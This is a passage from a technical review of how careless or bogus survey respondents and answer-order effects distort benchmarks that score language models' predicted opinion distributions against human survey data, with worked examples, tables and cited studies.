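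The first method used four trap questions whose true answer is almost certainly no. In the whole sample, 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist, and 9% said they received benefits from a government agency that closed in 1920. 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 8% said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which the United States built only two. Respondents who answered yes to any of the four questions were classed as bogus, which removed 18% of the sample.

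The second was Sentry, CloudResearch's commercial prescreening system. It asks a few questions before the survey, looks for yes-saying and irrelevant or pasted text, and checks the respondent's device and location. Nearly half of the sample failed at least one check, most often because of a poor open-ended answer.

The third method matched respondents to a voter file, a commercial database of nearly all registered US voters. Only 49% of respondents agreed to give their name and address, and 73% of those had a match, so this method discarded 64% of the sample.

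| Result after screening | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter file |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
| Answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic open-ended answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average advantage of the option listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
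| Kamala Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Trap questions and prescreening had similar benefits, although prescreening removed almost three times as many people. Voter-file matching made two of the three quality measures worse. The respondents who refused to give their name and address were mostly genuine, since only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a voter record, possibly somebody else's.

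All three methods made the vote estimate less accurate. Trump won by about two points, and the unscreened sample had a tie. Respondents who gave problematic open-ended answers favoured Trump by 29 points, and in an earlier Pew study of the 2020 election, habitual yes-sayers claimed to have voted for Joe Biden by margins of 34 to 51 points. Mercer suggests that many such respondents name whoever won. In 2024 this offset the sample's excess of genuine Harris supporters, and screening removed the offset. Removing bad answers can therefore move a target further from the truth.

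The people caught by the traps were probably a mixture of habitual yes-sayers and people who answered more haphazardly. The yes rates on the four traps add up to 33 points, and 18% of respondents fell for at least one, so those caught fell for just under two traps each on average. Someone who always says yes would have fallen for all four. But roughly a third of those caught must have said yes to at least ten of the 15 ordinary yes/no questions, judging by how far the rate dropped when they were removed. Random clicking would produce that many yeses only 15% of the time.

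### How each kind of careless answer changes entropy

Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs (2021) object to calling careless answers random in *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting*, because people cannot produce truly random sequences and some careless respondents follow a pattern such as 1-2-3-4-5. Published estimates of the share of careless respondents range from about 3% to 46%, and Schroeders and colleagues attribute much of that range to differences in what researchers count as careless.

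The usual estimate is that 8% to 12% of respondents in ordinary research samples are careless. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, found 11.3% among 1,112 Turkish students who filled in a paper questionnaire. One item told them to choose "Neutral", and anyone who chose something else counted as careless. A student who ticked "Neutral" for every item would have passed this check. If all the careless students had ticked at random among the five options, a fifth of them would have passed by luck, and the true share would have been about 14%.

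The effect on the target depends on which options careless respondents choose. The next table shows this for the question from the previous section, where sincere opinion is (0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.03), with 20% of respondents answering carelessly in different ways.

| What the careless 20% do | Recorded shares | Normalised entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody is careless | 0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.62 |
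| Choose evenly at random | 0.61, 0.21, 0.106, 0.074 | 0.76 |
| Always choose the first option | 0.76, 0.16, 0.056, 0.024 | 0.54 |
| Always choose the last option | 0.56, 0.16, 0.056, 0.224 | 0.80 |
| Choose one of the two middle options | 0.56, 0.26, 0.156, 0.024 | 0.76 |
| Always choose the first option, with the scale reversed for half of them | 0.66, 0.16, 0.056, 0.124 | 0.71 |

Habitual agreement sharpens the target distribution if most sincere respondents also agree, and flattens it if they don't. Straight-liners, who give the same answer to every question, have the same effect on a single question as random clickers if different people choose different options. A researcher can only spot them by comparing their answers across questions. Respondents who repeat 1-2-3-4 from the top of the page all choose the same option on any one question, but over a whole questionnaire they choose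 each option about equally often.

Pollsters can create noise that flattens the distribution of answers when they vary the order of the options. Careless respondents often choose whatever comes first. With a fixed order this inflates one option, but if each option comes first equally often, the careless answers spread evenly over all of them. In the 2024 survey, 43% chose the statement that undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally when it came first, and 34% chose it when it came second. If a fixed share of respondents always takes the first of two options, that share equals the difference, 9%. The other 91% would then have split 37/63, and the careless answers would have moved the pooled result just over one point closer to even, to 38.5/61.5.

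### Rare answers and small groups

Random answers distort rare options most in relative terms. With $N$ options, an option's recorded share is a multiple of its sincere share $p_i$:

$$\frac{t_i}{p_i} = 1 - \varepsilon + \frac{\varepsilon}{N p_i}$$

If 5% of respondents answer a four-option question at random, an option that 70% of the others choose falls to 67.8%, and one that 1% choose rises to 2.2%. Random answers also raise the average on scales where most people score low. *New principles and new paths needed for online research in mental health* (Donegan and Gillan, 2022) explains that careless respondents seem to have more severe psychiatric symptoms than average, because random ticks on a symptom questionnaire give a higher score than most healthy people's honest answers.

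Bogus respondents also answer the demographic questions, which is a further problem for benchmarks that score models against demographic groups. In the 2019 data, 10% of all respondents called themselves Hispanic, but 30% of the bogus ones did. Since about 4% of all interviews were bogus, roughly 12% of those from self-described Hispanics were bogus, compared with 3% of the rest. In another Pew survey, 24% of the opt-in respondents who said they were Hispanic also claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, compared with 2% of the others. For this reason alone, a target for Hispanic or young respondents in an opt-in survey could look flatter than other groups' targets.

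### Answers written with language models

*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* reports that 34% of participants from one popular platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. Model-written answers were more alike and more positive than answers people wrote before ChatGPT.

If models also picked the options on closed questions, the target distribution would probably become narrower. *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025) compared ratings by simulated respondents with human ratings. The simulated ratings varied much less in every condition, and their averages were closer to the ends of the scale. This contamination would make high-entropy predictions score worse. It could also favour the model under test if that model tends to answer like the one that produced the survey answers.

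It is less clear whether respondents use chatbots to answer the closed questions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) recorded keystrokes and pasted text in a survey about drones and privacy. Xu and Malkin suspected 8% of 50 respondents on the recruitment platform Prolific, and 84% of 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, of using a language model for open-ended answers. Only 67% of the suspected users correctly answered a multiple-choice comprehension question that current chatbots get right, against 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin think that some suspected users pasted in text from a chatbot but clicked through the closed questions themselves without reading, which would add ordinary careless noise to the closed answers.

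Fully automated respondents seem to be rare for now. A study by researchers at Prolific and several universities flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk (Retraction Watch, *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026). The flagged responses were so poor that they more likely came from old-fashioned scripts than from chatbots, since the chatbots the researchers tested did better than people on nearly every measure. Prolific paid for the study and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, add that an agent able to pass one survey's checks would still have to maintain a believable account on a panel that tracks its members over time. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

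### People without a settled view

Some random-looking answers come from people who are trying to answer properly. The political scientist Philip Converse described such answers in his 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, using a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice, compared with 10 in 20 expected by chance. Answers also matched about as well over four years as over two, which would be unlikely if people were gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that many respondents had no real opinion and chose a side on the spot. These answers became known as non-attitudes.

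If a fraction $s$ of people always repeat their answer and the rest toss a coin each time, the rate of agreement is $s + (1-s)/2$. Taken at face value, the figure of 13 in 20 (0.65) gives $s = 0.30$, so 70% of answers would be random. No attention check would find the people who answer at random, because they read the question.

Christopher Achen disputed this in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). He argued that people do hold stable positions, but that vague questions and crude answer scales make their answers scatter around those positions. After correcting for this measurement error, he found that the underlying attitudes hardly changed between interviews. Educated and politically interested respondents gave answers almost as unstable as everybody else's, which is hard to explain if the instability comes from having no opinion.

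Coin-tossing adds answers to every option in the target, while scatter moves them mostly to neighbouring options. If 20% of answers to the question in the table slip one step along the scale, the recorded shares become (0.58, 0.307, 0.082, 0.031), and normalised entropy rises from 0.62 to 0.72, compared with 0.76 under coin-tossing. The least popular option's share rises only from 3% to 3.1%. Coin-tossing and scatter could produce much the same shares in a single survey, so telling them apart takes repeat interviews.

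It also isn't obvious that a benchmark should remove this kind of noise. A company that uses a model to pilot a questionnaire wants to know what people will answer, including those who form an opinion only when asked. But if the aim is to learn what a population already believes, those people's answers are noise.

### Removing careless respondents

Screening is the simplest correction and requires no formula. It assumes that the check identifies careless respondents accurately, and that the genuine respondents it removes by mistake have the same opinions as those it keeps.

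The first assumption often fails. In the 2019 data, 84% of bogus respondents passed an attention check by choosing "Silver" as instructed. If 6% of a sample is bogus and the check removes 16% of those and nobody else, 5.1% of the remaining sample is still bogus. Schroeders and colleagues trained a machine-learning classifier to find careless respondents, and it clearly beat the standard statistical checks on simulated data. That advantage disappeared in an experiment with real people, some of whom were instructed to answer carelessly. Too many of the respondents the classifier flagged had been diligent.

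The second assumption is harder to test. Mercer's trap questions flagged Hispanic respondents 22 points more often than non-Hispanic white respondents. Much of this gap probably comes from bogus respondents who falsely claim to be Hispanic, but nobody can tell how much. Prescreening flagged people with a high-school education or less 13 points more often than college graduates. If some of them were poor readers, removing them makes the group's target reflect its better readers. Reweighting restores the group's size but not the opinions of the removed members. Donegan and Gillan raise a similar concern about psychiatric research, where lapses of attention can be a symptom of the condition under study. They also discuss a Mechanical Turk study whose researchers had good grounds to exclude 91% of more than 3,000 participants, which makes it hard to know whom the remaining 9% represent.

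### Subtracting the random answers

A researcher who knows ε can keep all the respondents and solve the mixing formula for sincere opinion:

$$p_i = \frac{t_i - \varepsilon/N}{1-\varepsilon}$$

For the recorded shares (0.61, 0.21, 0.106, 0.074) and a random share of 20%, subtracting 0.05 from each share and dividing by 0.8 gives back (0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.03) exactly. The results for other values of ε show what happens when the researcher assumes the wrong random share.

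| Assumed ε | First option | Second option | Third option | Fourth option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.650 | 0.206 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.20 (correct) | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.070 | 0.030 |
| 0.25 | 0.730 | 0.197 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| 0.35 | 0.804 | 0.188 | 0.028 | −0.021 |

A negative share appears when the assumed random share ε exceeds $N$ times the smallest recorded share, so the data set an upper limit on ε, here 29.6%. An assumed value of 25% is also wrong, but it produces no negative share to reveal the error.

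Negative shares can also arise by chance when ε is right. Suppose nobody sincerely chooses the fourth option, 5% of answers are random and 200 people respond. The fourth option should receive 2.5 answers on average, but more than half the time it will receive two or fewer, which makes its corrected share negative. Setting negative shares to zero would bias the shares of rare options upwards across many questions. Adding noise to the model's prediction, as in the previous section, also requires knowing ε but never produces a negative share.

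The formula also assumes that careless answers are spread evenly across the options. If the careless 20% had all chosen the first option, the recorded shares would be (0.76, 0.16, 0.056, 0.024), at a total variation distance of 0.06 from sincere opinion. Applying the correction with the right ε gives (0.888, 0.138, 0.008, −0.033), which raises the error to 0.19. A researcher who knew how the careless answers were distributed could subtract that distribution instead of the uniform one. Given the evidence on yes-saying and first-option bias, the uniform version looks risky for opt-in polls.

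There is one kind of survey in which the researcher does know both the amount of noise and its shape. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomised response as a way to ask embarrassing questions. The respondent privately spins a pointer, which lands on "I belong to the group" with probability $\pi$ and on "I do not belong to the group" otherwise, and then answers only whether the chosen statement is true. The interviewer never learns which statement it was. If a share $p$ belongs to the group, the share of yes answers is

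$$t = \pi p + (1-\pi)(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{t-(1-\pi)}{2\pi-1}.$$

With $\pi = 0.7$ and 38% yes answers, $p$ is 20%. This is the same correction as before, with two options and $\varepsilon = 2(1-\pi) = 0.6$. The method is less precise than a direct question that everyone answers honestly. With 1,000 respondents, its standard error is 3.8 points, compared with 1.3 for the direct question. It also relies on people following the pointer, and researchers cannot apply it to a poll that has already taken place.

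### Estimating the careless class

Mixture models try to estimate ε from the answers. They treat the sample as a mix of attentive and careless respondents and use each person's answers to many questions to estimate how likely that person is to be careless. For example, someone who agrees both that they are outgoing and that they are shy probably wasn't reading the questions. The researcher has to specify how attentive people's answers to different questions are related and what careless answering looks like, and a mistake about careless answering can bias the estimated share of careless respondents.

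Kim (2026), in *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding*, removes the need to describe the careless answers. The starting point is a more general version of the mixing formula, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964:

$$t = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_\theta + \varepsilon\, r$$

Here $p_\theta$ is a model of attentive answers with a few parameters $\theta$, and $r$ can be any distribution. Kim puts priors on $\varepsilon$ and $r$, then averages over all their values to find how well each $\theta$ fits the data. This average, the marginal likelihood, has an exact formula, and Kim gives an efficient way to compute it.

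Kim tested the method on simulated groups of 500 people who answered ten questions, with up to 40% of them careless. When careless respondents straight-lined or repeated a pattern, their total scores clustered at a few values and the method estimated the attentive respondents' average accurately. When they clicked at random, their totals overlapped with everyone else's and every method made errors. An ordinary mixture model, which uses the individual answers instead of the total, did better than Kim's method once 20% or more were careless. Kim's method is therefore weakest against evenly spread random answers, the kind that favours flat predictions.

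Results on real data were also mixed. Kim used personality questionnaires from 394 crowdworkers and took the 258 who passed an attention check as the reference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reference average for conscientiousness was 0.710. Kim's method gave 0.701, closer than the 0.668 obtained by ignoring carelessness. For agreeableness, the reference was 0.688, and the method's 0.645 was slightly further away than the 0.652 obtained by ignoring carelessness. The estimated careless share ranged from 8% to 28% across the five personality scales, although the same people had filled in all of them. Kim advises reading this estimate as the share of answers that depart from the model of attentive respondents, which can be smaller or larger than the share of careless people.

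An opinion benchmark has no such model of attentive respondents. Psychologists have some idea of how honest scores on a personality scale should be distributed, and Kim uses a standard two-parameter curve for them. No comparable theory predicts how Americans should split on gun control. If $p$ can be any distribution, it can match the recorded shares perfectly with ε at zero, and data from that one question give no reason to prefer another value. To estimate the careless share, a benchmark would need each respondent's answers to many questions, or trap questions in the original survey. A target made up only of published percentages has neither.

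## The census experiment: flat models look closest to groups with flat answers

Researchers often compare a model's default answers with those of several groups and conclude that the model best represents the group it matches most closely. But if the model's predictions are nearly uniform, the closest match will be the group with the flattest answers, whatever made them flat. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found that this effect explains much of the apparent agreement between models and particular groups.

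Their main test used facts about people instead of opinions. They took 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, on subjects such as sex, schooling, health insurance and income. About 3.2 million people answered the survey, so sampling noise is negligible. The researchers asked 43 language models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, one question at a time and read off the probabilities of the option letters, as in OpinionQA.

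Census questions differ greatly in how evenly their answers are spread. The sex question splits the population almost in half, while nearly everyone answers "No" when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months. Yet the models' answers to these two questions had similar entropy. Entropy depended much more on the model than on the question, and larger models generally gave flatter answers.

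### Averaging over the order of the answers

The models were responding largely to the letters labelling the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues shuffled the answers, so a model that responded only to their content would have chosen each letter equally often. None did, and models with a few billion parameters or fewer often chose "A" almost regardless of the answer beside it. When the researchers relabelled option B as "I", small models favoured "I" instead, perhaps because so many English sentences begin with that word.

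Letter bias can look like an opinion or a demographic profile. Listing "female" before "male" could make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, seem to represent a mostly female population, while the usual order would make it seem mostly male. Newer small models are also sensitive to answer order. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved the average answer of models built on Phi-3-mini by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

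To remove the bias, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked each question with its answers in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many, and averaged each answer's probability. After this adjustment, the base models, which are trained only to predict text, had a normalised entropy close to 1 on every question. The differences between large and small models disappeared.

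Averaging can also hide information that a model has. Suppose a model favours one answer to a two-option question by 4 to 1, but the letter A multiplies the odds of any answer by 20. When the favoured answer is labelled A, its odds are 80 to 1, or 98.8%. When it is labelled B, they are 4 to 20, or 16.7%. The average is 57.7%, with a normalised entropy of 0.98, whereas the preference without letter bias would be 80%, with an entropy of 0.72. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead would recover the 80% in this simple case. The near-uniform results therefore show that little information about the answers survived in the adjusted letter probabilities, but the models may still have had that information.

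### Closer to uniform than to the census

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each model's adjusted answers from the census, from each of the 50 states and from the uniform distribution. All the models were closer to uniform than to the US population or any state. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but its answers were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions. Rewording the prompts made little difference to the openly available models, even when the prompt told the model to answer as someone living in a US household.

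GPT-4 may still have predicted people's answers better than a uniform guess would have on the other 19 questions. If 90% of people answer yes and a model predicts 65%, its total variation distance is 0.15 from uniform and 0.25 from the people. The uniform guess is 0.40 from the people, so the model is a much better predictor even though its answer is closer to uniform than to theirs. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured what the models' answers resembled, not whether those answers carried useful information.

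The direction of the divergence also matters. The model's distribution comes first in the formula, so the divergence heavily penalises a model for giving probability to answers that few people choose. A flat model does this on every question with a rare answer, such as having recently given birth.

Instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, gave less uniform answers, but these were not consistently closer to people's answers. Their entropy varied more from question to question and was still generally higher than that of the census answers. Instruction tuning clearly reduced the distance from the census only for the largest models, those above about 70 billion parameters.

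### Why a flat model ranks groups by their entropy

When researchers ask whose views a model reflects by default, they compare one prediction $q$ with the answers $p_g$ of many groups $g$. The squared distance between them splits into three parts:

$$\sum_i (p_{g,i}-q_i)^2 = \sum_i (p_{g,i}-u_i)^2 + \sum_i (q_i-u_i)^2 - 2\sum_i (p_{g,i}-u_i)(q_i-u_i)$$

The first sum on the right measures how far the group's answers are from uniform. The middle sum depends only on the model, so it is the same for every group. The last sum is subtracted, so it lowers the total when the model and the group depart from uniform in the same direction. It shrinks to zero as the model's prediction approaches uniform. For a perfectly flat model, the ranking of groups therefore depends only on how flat their answers are.

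Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves roughly the same way for distributions near uniform. With Kullback–Leibler divergence and the group's distribution as the first argument, ranking the groups by closeness to a flat model gives exactly the same order as ranking them by entropy. In the reverse direction, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used, the two rankings still agree on any two-option question, but with more options a single rare answer can make them differ.

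This can mislead even when a model isn't perfectly flat. Suppose 45% of one group and 85% of another answer yes, and the model gives yes a probability of 60%. The model's most likely answer matches the second group's majority, but its prediction is 0.15 from the first group and 0.25 from the second. It would look closer to the second group only if it gave yes a probability above 65%.

In the census data, every model appeared more aligned with the states whose answers had higher entropy, even before the order adjustment. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA scoring rules, on about 1,500 Pew questions with 60 US groups and about 2,300 questions with 60 countries. They left out OpenAI's models because of the cost. The remaining models were all closer to uniform than to any group or country, and their alignment scores again rose with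 the entropy of the group's answers. The exceptions, on the Pew questions before the order adjustment, were Llama 2 70B Chat and the two Llama 3 Instruct models, whose initial training had used the most computing power.

### Another explanation for OpinionQA's group rankings

Santurkar and colleagues had found that the base models they tested all resembled similar groups: people with lower incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. They suggested this was because the models had learned from similar parts of the internet and so from similar writers. All the models they tested, tuned or not, matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly. They pointed out that hardly anyone over 65 had worked on the human feedback used to tune OpenAI's models.

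The entropy of the groups' answers gives a simpler explanation for both findings. On the same Pew surveys, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the low-income, moderate, Protestant and Catholic groups had the answers closest to uniform within their categories of income, ideology and religion. People over 65 and widowed people had the answers furthest from uniform within the categories of age and marital status. A model that gave every option the same probability would have produced the same pattern, regardless of its training data.

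The income scores of ada, the smallest model in OpinionQA, fit this account. Its similarity falls steadily from 0.833 for people earning under $30,000 to 0.807 for those earning $100,000 or more. The evidence for ada is indirect, since the later Pew analysis did not rerun OpenAI's models, and training data could add to the effect of entropy. But a ranking that a uniform guess would reproduce isn't evidence about whose writing a model learned from.

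### Group entropy is not the same as noise

Answers to the sex question in the census experiment are almost uniform because the population is about half male and half female. Removing every careless answer would leave them that way, so the experiment provides no evidence about careless respondents. Opinions can also be flat for genuine reasons. For example, moderates may be split on an issue that divides liberals from conservatives.

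Still, random answers would bring a group closer to a flat model in the same way as real disagreement. Take two groups with the same sincere opinion distribution, (0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.03), in which 3% and 12% of respondents answer at random. These percentages are roughly the shares of bogus respondents among non-Hispanic and self-described Hispanic respondents in the 2019 Pew data. The total variation distance from a uniform prediction is 0.437 for the first group and 0.396 for the second, so the model seems to represent the second group better even though the groups' sincere opinions are identical.

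Noise alone is unlikely to explain ada's income ranking. Its scores for the poorest and richest groups differ by 0.026. In Suh and colleagues' data, a uniform guess was on average 0.178 from the target on contentious questions. If ada had been perfectly flat and the two groups had equally lopsided sincere opinions, the share of random answers would have to be about 15 percentage points higher among the poorest than among the richest to produce that gap. That is implausible for a panel with about 1% bogus respondents, even allowing for some inattentive members. If flatness explains the gap at all, most of it must come from real differences in how divided the groups are. Noise could contribute more in opt-in surveys.

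### What the option letters leave out

All these results depend on option-letter probabilities, which can understate the information in a model. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?*, Jahanparast, Hong and Chang trained simple predictors called probes on models' internal activations. Across 22 demographic groups, the probes' predictions matched the human answer distributions 52–66% better than the models' own outputs did. The researchers traced the discrepancy to the final step, which converts the model's internal state into probabilities for words.

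A better average score may not help much in telling groups apart. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) trained a probe on one small component of Mistral-7B, an open model. The probe's predictions were 21–31% closer to the survey results than the model's answers were, so it had access to more information about public opinion in general than those answers showed. On individual questions, however, it recovered almost none of the ranking of the groups. Replacing the whole demographic identity in the prompt also changed the model's answers by less than 2% of their error, so the model answered nearly the same way for every group.

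### Newer models

The models in the census experiment date from 2024 or earlier. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey and compared the results with a uniform guess. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, the largest base model they tested using option letters, scored about as badly as the uniform guess. They suspect that the model was biased towards certain answer positions.

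In the main test, models answered in free text without seeing the options, and a second model sorted the replies into categories. Three base models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families beat the uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons on Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 of 21 on total variation. Their errors were mostly between neighbouring options. The base models also reproduced much of the pattern of differences between groups (the rank correlations with the human pattern were 0.61 to 0.75), but their differences were only about 70% of the real size.

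We can use the study's published distances for each group to check whether a model does best on the groups with the flattest answers. The study's prompts named each group, unlike those in the census experiment, so the models could make a different prediction for each one.

| Total variation distance from the group's answers | Uniform guess | Olmo 3 7B base, stated percentages | Olmo 3 7B base, free text | Claude Opus 4.6, stated percentages |
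| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very conservative | 0.235 | 0.268 | 0.270 | 0.174 |
| Protestant | 0.245 | 0.241 | 0.222 | 0.141 |
| Upper income | 0.247 | 0.258 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Republican | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.276 | 0.164 |
| Democrat | 0.325 | 0.327 | 0.237 | 0.124 |
| Very liberal | 0.343 | 0.365 | 0.253 | 0.119 |

When the small Olmo model stated percentages, its errors closely followed those of the uniform guess, and it did worst on Democrats and the very liberal. In free text, its errors had almost no relation to how flat the groups' answers were. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reversed the pattern, with its smallest error for the very liberal, whose answers were furthest from uniform. Six groups and one subject are too few for a general rule, but group entropy does not determine the results of a model that has good information about the groups and is given the one to predict. The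 reversal may occur because lopsided answers are easier to predict when a model can already identify the leading side.

When many current models answer as individuals, their answers vary too little, which is the opposite of the base models' fault in the census experiment. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models with people on dilemmas with two possible actions. Even where people split about evenly, repeated answers from the same model agreed more than 91% of the time on average. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) asked ten commercial models each question from the European Social Survey 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer every time on 77% of questions, GPT-5.5 on 54% and DeepSeek V4 on 15%.

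A sharp model distorts group comparisons in the other direction. If it puts all its probability on one option, its total variation distance from a group is one minus the share of the group that chose that option, so groups that mostly chose that option look closest and divided groups look further away. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (Hong, Caldas and Liu, 2025) found the equivalent pattern across OpinionQA's contentious questions, where GPT-3.5-Turbo's sampled answers were further from people's answers when those answers had higher entropy.

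This may explain part of another OpinionQA result. The heavily tuned text-davinci-003 reversed ada's income ranking, scoring 0.692 for the poorest group and 0.708 for the richest. Santurkar and colleagues noted that such shifts matched the backgrounds of the people who gave OpenAI feedback. But a model that becomes sharper will also tend to move away from groups with flat answers. Sharpness can't explain everything, because it doesn't determine which answers the model favours. The same model scored 0.721 for liberals and 0.661 for the very conservative, a much larger gap than for income.

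Random answers have the opposite effect on a sharp model's scores. In the earlier example of two like-minded groups, a model that puts all its probability on the most popular answer is 0.314 from the group with 3% random answers and 0.354 from the group with 12%. The sharp model therefore appears to represent the noisier group worse by 0.04, the same amount by which the flat model appeared to represent it better.

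Recent rankings of groups need the same check. Wightman and colleagues found that the models they tested agreed more with richer and better-educated Europeans. Their score measures how close each model's most frequent answer is to each respondent's answer, so it depends on how varied a group's answers are as well as on their average. If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, a group in which everyone says 3 scores 1.0, while a group split evenly between 2 and 4 scores 0.8, even though its average is also 3.

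*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) ranks countries by the OpinionQA score, using percentages stated by the model. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt, a gap they attribute to the amount of text available in different languages. They also scored the average human distribution against each country, and DeepSeek-R1 fell further below that baseline for Egypt than for the United States. This is a useful partial check, since pooling many countries' answers produces a fairly flat distribution. But a model with even flatter predictions would also fall below the baseline in countries where people largely agree. Scoring a uniform guess against each country would show how much of the ranking comes from the countries' own answers.

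## Two benchmarks in which a uniform guess beats several language models

In both benchmarks, a uniform guess beat some of the language models tested on the same survey questions, mainly because the losing models were overconfident. Random answers from respondents probably mattered only in a set of book ratings by online crowd workers.

### Letter probabilities and stated percentages

Meister and colleagues used three sets of questions. The first was 100 contentious questions from OpinionQA, on which they compared the models with six groups of Americans. The second was the 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which countries differed most. For the third, they asked 346 crowd workers to rate, on a four-point scale, how likely they were to read books from a New York Times list of 235. Each book received about 18 ratings from each of four groups: men, women, Democrats and Republicans.

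Each prompt named a group, and some also included five examples of the group's real answers. The models expressed their predictions in the three ways described earlier. The table gives total variation distances, averaged over the three datasets and both kinds of prompt. Anthropic does not give users letter probabilities, so its models have no entry in the first two columns.

| Mean total variation distance | Letter probabilities | Letter probabilities, temperature-scaled | 30 written answers | Stated percentages |
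| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude Opus | – | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |
| Claude Haiku | – | – | 0.309 | 0.254 |

The uniform guess scored 0.363. All three models tested on letter probabilities did worse than that, and all five models that stated percentages did better. GPT-4 had the worst letter-probability score in the table but nearly the best score for stated percentages, so its poor letter-probability score can't be explained by a complete lack of information about the groups.

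On the OpinionQA questions, GPT-4's letter probabilities scored 0.499 and the uniform guess scored 0.381, where lower is better. By the bound derived earlier, random answers could have put the uniform guess ahead only if they made up at least 13% of all answers, but only about 1% of respondents in Pew's panel are bogus.

Meister and colleagues also report a score of 0.712 for a prediction that puts all its probability on each group's most popular answer. This figure seems to be wrong. With four options, the uniform guess's distance is at most three times the amount by which the top answer's share exceeds 0.25. That distance was 0.223 on the book ratings, so the top share averaged at least 0.324, and putting all the probability on the top answer should give an average distance of at most 0.676. The published figure for the books is 0.700, not far from the 0.75 that a randomly chosen option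 would score. Knowing the most popular answer therefore helps more than this baseline suggests.

### Temperature scaling as hedging

Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one:

$$q_i^{(\tau)} = \frac{q_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature $\tau$ above 1 flattens the prediction. A 99/1 split becomes 82/18 at $\tau = 3$ and 61/39 at $\tau = 10$. The options keep the same ranking, but the prediction is nearly uniform at very high temperatures.

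According to their appendix, Meister and colleagues chose the temperature for each dataset and prompt type that gave the smallest total variation distance from the same human answer distributions they were scoring against. This adds information that didn't come from the model about how divided people typically are on that dataset, though a single number can't encode the answers to a hundred questions. Someone without survey results would have to use a temperature chosen on other questions.

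Scaling took GPT-4 from 0.550 to 0.273. Flattening its predictions completely would have taken it to 0.363 without any information about the groups, so up to 0.187 of the improvement, about two thirds, could be hedging. The remaining 0.090 requires information about the groups, which must already have been present in the relative sizes of the letter probabilities. The shares due to hedging and to information differ greatly by dataset.

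| Total variation distance, mean of both prompts | OpinionQA | GlobalOpinionQA | Book ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform guess | 0.381 | 0.486 | 0.223 |
| GPT-4, letter probabilities | 0.499 | 0.484 | 0.666 |
| GPT-4, temperature-scaled | 0.212 | 0.303 | 0.308 |
| GPT-4, stated percentages | 0.180 | 0.279 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3 70B, letter probabilities | 0.452 | 0.455 | 0.577 |
| Llama 3 70B, temperature-scaled | 0.406 | 0.491 | 0.512 |
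| Llama 3 70B, stated percentages | 0.219 | 0.281 | 0.233 |

On GlobalOpinionQA, GPT-4 started level with the uniform guess, so its whole improvement of 0.18 reflects information. On OpinionQA, about 40% of the improvement could be hedging. On the book data, GPT-4 improved by 0.36 but still did worse than the uniform guess, so the whole improvement could be hedging.

Even after temperature scaling flattened its letter probabilities, Llama scored worse than the uniform guess on all three datasets. Ranking the options wrongly would not explain this. No temperature can correct a wrong order, but a very high one makes the probabilities nearly uniform, so the best temperature would have given Llama about the same score as the uniform guess.

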